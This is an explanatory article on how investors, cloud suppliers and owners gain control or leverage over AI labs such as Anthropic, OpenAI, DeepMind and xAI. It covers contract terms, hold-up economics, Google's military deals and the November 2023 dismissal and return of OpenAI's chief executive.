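# Investor and partner leverage over AI labs

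## How an outside company gains influence over an AI lab

AI labs are companies that develop large general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known independent ones, and both depend on much larger technology firms for money, computing power and customers. Often one firm provides all three. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that they also held shares in Anthropic worth more than $300 billion at the price of its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. What such a partner can get from a lab, or stop it from doing, depends on the terms of their deal, which vary widely.

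Labs need partners this large mainly for computing. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and serving it to customers takes additional computing. At its listing, Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The commitments are about 27 times that revenue, so even spread over many years they require outside capital, and few firms own enough data centres to supply the computing.

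Much of what the public knows about the contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator. For the 2025 report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, FTC staff obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that cloud companies, which rent out computers in their own data centres, were by far OpenAI and Anthropic's largest source of money and computing power. The documents only go up to September 2024, and the partners have since changed some of the terms.

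### Control and leverage

Control is the legal power to decide, above all to appoint and remove directors. Leverage is the ability to change a decision without the legal power to make it, by granting or withholding something the decision-maker needs. A shareholder who can dismiss the board has control whether or not the lab needs anything from that shareholder, but a supplier who can send next year's chips to a rival has leverage only as long as the lab cannot find chips elsewhere.

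### Shares, notes and seats

Voting shares give their holder a say in electing directors, and a holder with more than half the votes can normally replace the whole board. Hart (2017) argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, that investors want votes as well as a claim on the profits because no contract can list everything a manager might do with their money. A manager might overpay herself, cling to her job or follow a strategy the investor thinks foolish, and votes let the investor step in. Voting power can also depend on the company's performance. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture capital, the financing of young companies, in which investors often gained voting or board control if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and gave up most of it if the company did very well.

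Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value but no ordinary vote. Anthropic's Class N shares carry a vote only where the law requires one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They generally convert to ordinary voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gains a vote that the partner did not have. The partner itself can keep the shares, sell them or decline to buy more. The lab may also limit the size of the partner's stake. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that a contract capped Google's stake in Anthropic at 15%.

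A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until then the lender has no vote, but its claim to repayment usually ranks ahead of the shareholders if the company fails. Whether the lender gets a vote after conversion depends on the class of share in the agreement. The lender also gains when the company's valuation rises. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion non-cash loss on its notes and similar instruments, mainly because its own valuation had risen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A note gives its holder the most leverage when repayment falls due and the borrower is short of money, because the lender can then ask for something in return for more time.

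A consent right lets an investor block a listed act, such as a merger or the creation of a new share class, but doesn't let it force the lab to act. If the lab must create a new share class to raise money by a certain date, however, the investor can demand something in return for its consent. Rights to be consulted or to get advance notice are much weaker, because neither entitles the partner to a particular decision. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and at least one in which the cloud company got advance notice of important decisions.

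A board seat gives an outside company one vote among the directors and access to board papers, though the director owes her duties to the lab, regardless of who appointed her. An observer can attend meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, so it kept most of the benefit of the seat.

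### Money and machines on conditions

Investors often pay in instalments. Fortune reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion upfront and $30 billion dependent on milestones. The investor must pay if the milestones are clear and the lab meets them. It has leverage when a milestone is vague, or when a change to the plan would make one harder to reach.

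A lab can spend cloud credits only on the issuer's cloud. Cash investments often had a similar effect in the contracts that FTC staff read, because the lab promised to spend a large part of the money on the cloud company that invested it. The staff describe this as circular spending. Some labs also got discounts well beyond certain advertised ones, and they may lose these if they move to another provider.

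A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for a set amount of computing whether or not the lab uses it. Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Such a commitment makes it expensive to leave a supplier, since a lab that moves its work to a rival before the term ends has to pay both companies, but it gives the supplier no say in what the lab builds.

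An exclusivity clause goes further by committing the lab to buy from, sell through or license to only one partner. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. A right of first refusal is milder, and gives the partner the chance to supply on given terms before a rival can. FTC staff also describe parity terms, which in at least one partnership required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. The lab therefore couldn't release a new model on its own first. This gives the partner something close to a say over release dates, because it can delay a launch if its cloud isn't ready.

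Under a revenue share, the lab pays its partner a fixed percentage of sales, even while the lab runs at a loss. The partner cannot use this arrangement to stop a sale or set a price, but it gains leverage because a lab that wants a lower percentage must offer something in return.

A technology licence lets a partner use the lab's models or methods, so the partner has less to fear if the relationship ends. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation." One cloud company in the FTC study treated its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive. The lab's threat to leave such a partner weakens each year as the partner learns more.

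Labs also sell through a partner's cloud, where business customers already have accounts. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, Reuters reported. The partner can see the lab's prices and terms, collects customers' payments and chooses how hard to promote the product. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic acknowledged that what the cloud companies learn about its prices could influence how they allocate computing and how aggressively they sell its models.

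### The hold-up problem

Most of these terms would matter less if a lab could change partners quickly. A lab that can't is exposed to what economists call hold-up, which arises when one side makes an investment that is worth much less in any other use and the other side can then demand better terms. Oliver Williamson put this problem at the centre of his account of why firms exist, in work of 1975 and 1985 (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2016).

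Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract for pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it. The mine can charge a high price to switch to low-ash coal because the plant has no other mine nearby.

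In a hypothetical example, a lab considers spending $80 million to rewrite its software for one supplier's chips. The work would be worth $100 million to the lab if it stays with that supplier and $40 million if it leaves. Once the lab has spent the money, the two sides can bargain over the $60 million difference. If they split it equally, the lab gets $40 million plus $30 million, or $70 million, which is less than it spent. A lab that expects this won't do the work, even though it would create $20 million more than it cost.

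The parties can often write a better contract, and the theory of Sanford Grossman and Hart (1986) and of Hart and John Moore (1990) applies only to what they cannot write into one. In their theory, the owner of the asset has the right to decide those matters, called the residual control right. If a power plant buys the mine that supplies its coal, it can order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager now needs permission to try her own ideas and may lose part of the gain from them, so she has less reason to develop them. Williamson had been vaguer about this drawback of ownership. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if the manager is indispensable, since she can then demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal. The point also applies to AI labs, where a buyer gets the computers and the code but cannot own the researchers.

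Hold-up can run both ways between a lab and its cloud supplier. Writing software for particular chips makes it harder for the lab to switch suppliers. FTC staff found that Amazon's and Nvidia's programming tools each worked only with their own company's AI chips. Moving to another cloud is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A supplier that knows switching is hard can demand better terms when the contract is renewed, or whenever the lab needs something the contract does not cover, such as early access to new chips.

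Suppliers also invest in equipment tailored to a particular lab. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and cloud companies have designed their chips around a lab's needs. If the machines suit one customer best, that customer can ask for a discount when the contract ends. One cloud company in the FTC study was not very worried about its lab defaulting, because it thought it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That reasoning is sound in a shortage, and Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2024 that they were short of AI capacity. In a glut, the machines could stand idle, and the lab would have the stronger bargaining position.

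The power plant's owner could also have protected itself by building equally far from several mines and accepting higher transport costs. Anthropic has done something similar. Its Series H funding announcement listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's machines.

### Three legal forms that limit investors

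A lab can also limit investors' power in its own governing documents. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board must use its assets for a stated purpose. If the nonprofit can also appoint a company's directors, investors can own most of the company's value and still be unable to replace anyone on the board. The leading example is the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. A trust with no claim on the profits can also appoint directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share that elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

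Public benefit corporation status changes what directors must consider but doesn't determine who picks them. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

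The duty is hard to enforce. Directors satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company promises to benefit, and those people cannot sue. Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file can sue. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune gave for Anthropic in June 2026, 2% came to about $19.3 billion, but since the listing, $2 million of shares is enough.

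### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab is an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation worth $100 billion, with a billion shares. Partner A owns 300 million of them, all non-voting, and has no other contract with the lab. Partner B owns no shares, but it supplies 800 of the lab's 1,000 megawatts of computing for $500 million a month, under a contract with a year left. The lab uses half its computing to serve customers, who pay $1 billion a month, and half to train new models. The directors decide to hold back a profitable model for more safety tests, and both partners object.

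A cannot block the decision, because it cannot vote the directors out. It can sue, because section 367 counts outstanding shares whether or not they vote. A suit would take up the directors' time and might delay them, but they should win if they informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest. A has more leverage if it withholds money. Suppose the lab wants to raise $10 billion. At $100 a share, it would issue 100 million new shares. If A stays out and nervous new investors will pay only $80, the lab must issue 125 million, and the new investors get 11.1% of a company now worth $110 billion, or $12.2 billion of value for $10 billion. The existing owners lose $2.2 billion between them, including about $670 million lost by A. With a consent right over new shares, A could stop the fundraising altogether.

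B has no vote and no standing to sue under section 367, and for a year it must deliver what it promised. But if the lab needs extra chips for the launch and the contract does not cover them, B can delay the lab by serving other customers first. It can also decline to renew the contract. Suppose the lab can add replacement capacity at 50 megawatts a month. If B refuses to renew at the last minute, the lab starts with 200 megawatts and needs 500 just to serve its customers. It loses 60% of sales in the first month, 50% in the second and so on, for a total of $2.1 billion. Lower computing bills would offset some of that, but the lab could not train anything for seven months and would need sixteen months to regain its original capacity. With a year's warning, it could line up 600 megawatts in time, and the threat would shrink to a 200-megawatt shortfall.

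B also loses money if it refuses. It loses $1 billion in rent if it finds new customers for the machines within two months, and $6 billion if they stand idle for a year. B would lose more if it also owned shares in A. If cutting off A reduced A's value by a fifth, an investor with a 30% stake would lose $6 billion. A large stake therefore gives a lab some protection against its supplier, though less if the supplier sells rival AI and can win the customers the lab can no longer serve.

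## DeepMind as a lab that Google owns outright

Google's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote, but Google owns all of DeepMind, the London AI lab it bought in January 2014. The sale gave Google legal control, which DeepMind's founders had tried to limit with promises they obtained beforehand. They later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure.

### What the founders asked for

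Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could match or beat people at every kind of intellectual task. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a magazine investigation that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Hassabis did not have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. But he wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He had the most leverage during those months, because he could still refuse to sell.

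*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a contract in which Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google also agreed to an ethics board. At the time of the sale, The Verge's *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots* relayed a report that DeepMind had made a joint board a condition of the deal, and that the board would set rules for how Google could use the technology.

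Hodson later uncovered a more ambitious document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and both companies signed before the sale. A person familiar with the deal told him it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take the technology unilaterally. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian he could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to oversee how the buyer used its inventions.

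Even if Hodson's source described the agreement correctly, it covered only AGI, which nobody had built, so Google could direct everything DeepMind made in the meantime. The agreement would also have been hard to enforce, because DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, which could replace DeepMind's directors before they filed. The promise would have been much safer if an outside body whose members Google could not remove had the right to sue. Hodson doesn't report any such right, and the companies kept the board's membership secret.

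Bringing in outsiders had its own problems. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a book on DeepMind quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The book says Hassabis was angry because they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against him when OpenAI was founded as a rival. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, which drew on documents from the OpenAI court case, quotes Musk as writing that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Whatever his motives, Musk had a point, because a board with the three founders on it might have kept AGI out of Google's hands but would still have left a handful of people in charge of it.

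### Independence on Google's terms

Google interfered little for several years. Hodson attributes this partly to staff loyalty, since many researchers felt closer to Hassabis than to Google and could easily have found work at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially in 2016, when its AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go. Larry Page, who co-founded Google and then ran its parent company, Alphabet, was sympathetic to the work.

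Google had leverage over the founders too. They had to stay for a set period to receive all their compensation from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended this period by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million.

Google showed how quickly it could step in when it took over DeepMind's health business. Suleyman had set up the division in 2016 to build an app, Streams, that would warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. He promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and news came five days later that it would absorb DeepMind's. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and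 that everyone had agreed to the merger. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and according to several people Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this.

### The autonomy talks

Meanwhile, the founders were negotiating for a new legal structure. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had failed. Hassabis had told staff on a video call the month before that the talks were over, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Among other ideas, the founders had asked for a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

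Google replied that giving DeepMind more independence made no sense when it had put so much money into the lab, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's summary of Olson's report. DeepMind's accounts confirm that the sums were large. In 2017 it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. In 2019 it lost £477 million, or about $660 million, which is more than Google had paid to buy it. Under a nonprofit structure, Google might have kept covering such losses without controlling what it got in return. The founders had little to offer in exchange for independence because they had already sold their shares. Their main remaining threat was to resign and take researchers with them.

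Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified it as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and did not mention the board promised in 2014. These executives may well object to a project, but they work for the company they are reviewing. DeepMind said it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

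In April 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, makes Google's Gemini models. Running it gave Hassabis a larger staff and a bigger role in Google's products. But the 2014 promises required separating DeepMind's technology from Google's, and the merger made that much harder.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor as head of the unit, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several engineers worried that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Google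 disputed this, saying that London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy. That autonomy depends on Google's goodwill, since Google can change the reporting lines whenever it likes.

### What became of the military promise

Perrigo reported that by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. There is no public account of how the 2014 contract lost its force. Google had separately committed, in its published AI principles, to avoid building weapons or surveillance technology. It removed that language in February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the decision, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

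When Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build AGI, Hassabis said he had not. He argued that AI companies needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not win out. He added that anyone could now download capable open models, so Google could keep less out of military hands by refusing than it once could. He said Google would focus its custom work on fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He insisted that his principle had not changed, because a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

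These are serious reasons for a change of policy, but they don't show that Google kept its promise. The founders had asked for a ban, and a ban is useful because it holds even when the company later thinks the benefits of breaking it outweigh the harm. Hassabis's test lets Google weigh the benefits against the harm each time.

Google went further on 27 April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose," according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. That is much broader than cyber defence and biosecurity. Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making." Charlie Bullock of the Institute for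 Law and AI said that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The deal also reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026). Google called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract, and a spokesperson said the company was proud to be among the leading AI labs and technology firms that support national security.

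OpenAI and xAI, which do not belong to Google, had accepted the same terms earlier in the year, so ownership alone does not explain the decision. Anthropic refused the terms in February, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which led to a months-long legal battle. Anthropic's leaders could refuse even though Google was a large shareholder. But once Google had decided to sign, DeepMind's managers could only object or resign, because they had no legal power to withhold the models.

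### Staff protests and Google's reply

Employee protests have sometimes changed Google's decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the work. But when staff protested in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that Google shares with Amazon, Google fired more than two dozen of them.

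In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They also asked for a new governance body, ten years after Google promised the founders an ethics board. Google took no decisive action in response.

More than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, wrote to Pichai just before the April 2026 deal and urged him to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not know about harmful uses on classified networks or stop them. Google signed within hours, and staff learned of it from the press. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June and wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.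 Two colleagues, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had helped organise a demonstration outside the London office and concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, as quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, gives staff dedicated channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Liguori's point about strikes is probably right as far as leverage goes. Google can ignore a letter with little harm to itself if its signers keep working. Losing researchers it cannot easily replace does more harm, and Google lost several in June 2026, including Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and went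 to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. Fortune does not attribute either departure to the military contracts.

### What DeepMind gained from ownership

DeepMind gained a lot in return for its independence. It could lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year without raising money from new investors. That gave it time for work with no quick return, such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction program for which Hassabis and Jumper won their Nobel prize. It also had access to one of the world's largest supplies of computing power. Anthropic has had to commit many times its revenue to secure similar access.

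Ownership also removes much of the hold-up problem. If DeepMind adapts its software to Google's chips, Google has little reason to take advantage by raising the chips' price, because it would be charging itself. Ownership makes responsibility clearer too. Staff who objected to the Pentagon deal knew that Pichai could stop it. When a lab and a separate cloud company share customers, each can blame the other.

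DeepMind's funding was still conditional. In 2019 researchers worried that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, would cut their budget as she had reined in other loss-making units. Google is DeepMind's only backer, so DeepMind cannot look for a replacement as an independent lab could. Perrigo argues that Google's computing power gave it more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit, since only a few companies have enough to build AGI.

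Some of Google's senior researchers have since chosen a looser arrangement. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google will be an investor and its cloud provider, but Dean expects more freedom than he had at a public company. Axios reported that he told the New York Times the new company might sometimes put other aims ahead of its finances. He will still rely on Google for computing, and his freedom will depend on the contract and on who holds the votes.

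### xAI under its founder

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has had an owner of a different kind. Musk started it in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI, according to OpenAI, which was fighting him in court when it gave this account. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but reportedly gave up that status, and in 2026 Musk merged it into SpaceX, which also supplies computing to Anthropic. Because he controlled both companies, he did not have to bargain with an outside parent as DeepMind's founders did. But public benefit status is weak protection against a controlling shareholder, since shareholders can vote to drop it. In 2016 Musk had objected to what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one mind to rule the world, yet at xAI he gave himself far more control than Hassabis ever had at DeepMind under Google.

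## Microsoft's part in the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but, unlike Google with DeepMind, did not own the lab and had no vote on who ran it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, Microsoft learned of it only minutes before he did. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

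Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's role comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the court dismissed his claims in May because he had sued too late. It therefore never decided how much power Microsoft had over the board.

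### The position on 16 November

OpenAI was a nonprofit with a company beneath it that took investors' money, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023), these three independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they would lose no money if its value collapsed.

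Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights," as one of its executives later testified. It had consent rights over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the court documents. But the board did not need Microsoft's consent to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion.

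OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft in turn relied on OpenAI for much of its core AI development, because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called his company's reliance on OpenAI "a massive dependency" in his testimony.

### From the dismissal to the return

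On Thursday night, the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck." The board then said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." It had removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company. He quit within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

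Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had "one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion, almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI.

Just after the dismissal, OpenAI also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement," Drew reported for The Information. The deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI, which he had left in 2020. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles," according to the Marketing AI Institute.

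By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to join Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the directors still resisting.

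The two sides settled on Tuesday night. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.

### Why the board dismissed him

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever brought her serious concerns about Altman. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior," including problems with honesty and candour, rather than to any one action, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live. McCauley said in a video deposition that the directors were worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had joined the board believing its structure could resist investor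 pressure. But the structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and she had "real doubts" that the directors could trust what Altman told them.

Both women learned that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman answered that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed building a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release itself. Even by his account, the board that legally controlled OpenAI did not know when it would release what became its most important product.

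Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his deposition, he described sending the independent directors a 52-page memo, for which Murati had supplied most of the screenshots. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

Nadella knew none of this on the day. He testified that he had asked the directors for specifics but could not get clear answers, and that he thought there might have been some "jealousies" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). In an email that Sunday, Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Microsoft's executives therefore saw a quarrel that the board had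 handled badly, while Toner and McCauley saw a chief executive they could not supervise, and both views may be accurate.

WilmerHale found that the board had lost trust in Altman and that its decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. When the review ended, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," as Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported. Their complaint still bears on safety, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them have little way of knowing whether a model has passed its safety checks.

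### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. In Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's newest model, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, found that it had approved only one.

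Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint body had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale's finding suggests the directors were less worried about the model than about how little they knew. A partner that both helps review a model and wants to use it in its own products has a reason to hurry the review, and OpenAI's directors had no power over Microsoft's staff.

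The evidence about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. In a related accusation, Sutskever's memo said Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about the joint body. But Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had heard this from Murati, had not asked the colleague, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

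### What made the directors give way

The staff's threat to leave put the most direct pressure on the board, because an AI lab is worth little without its researchers. If nearly everyone had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company that could not function. One signatory, the research scientist Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

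It is hard to say how many employees would have left. The letter said only that they "may choose to resign," and refusing to sign became awkward once most colleagues had signed. Signing also did not always mean supporting Altman. For Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Microsoft's offer was effectively a threat. She testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

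The offer made leaving much less financially risky for other employees, who had a lot to lose if OpenAI failed. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate comes to about $32 million per employee, though the sums must have varied enormously. The dismissal had also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, which the press had reported that autumn. By promising jobs and preparing to match their unvested shares, Microsoft reduced both risks. But Microsoft did not start the revolt. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, and GeekWire's chronology places this before Nadella's public offer.

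OpenAI's venture capital investors wanted Altman back too. Fortune (2023) reported that they might have funded a new company led by him and Brockman, but not if the two joined Microsoft. The investors would then have been left with possibly worthless shares in a company that had lost its leaders. One venture firm reportedly helped draft the employees' letter. These financial interests explain why staff and investors pushed so hard, but not why three directors without shares gave way.

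Those directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission, according to the employees' letter and Sutskever. A nonprofit that believes its company has become dangerous could reasonably prefer to close it, though many people found Toner's reply shocking.

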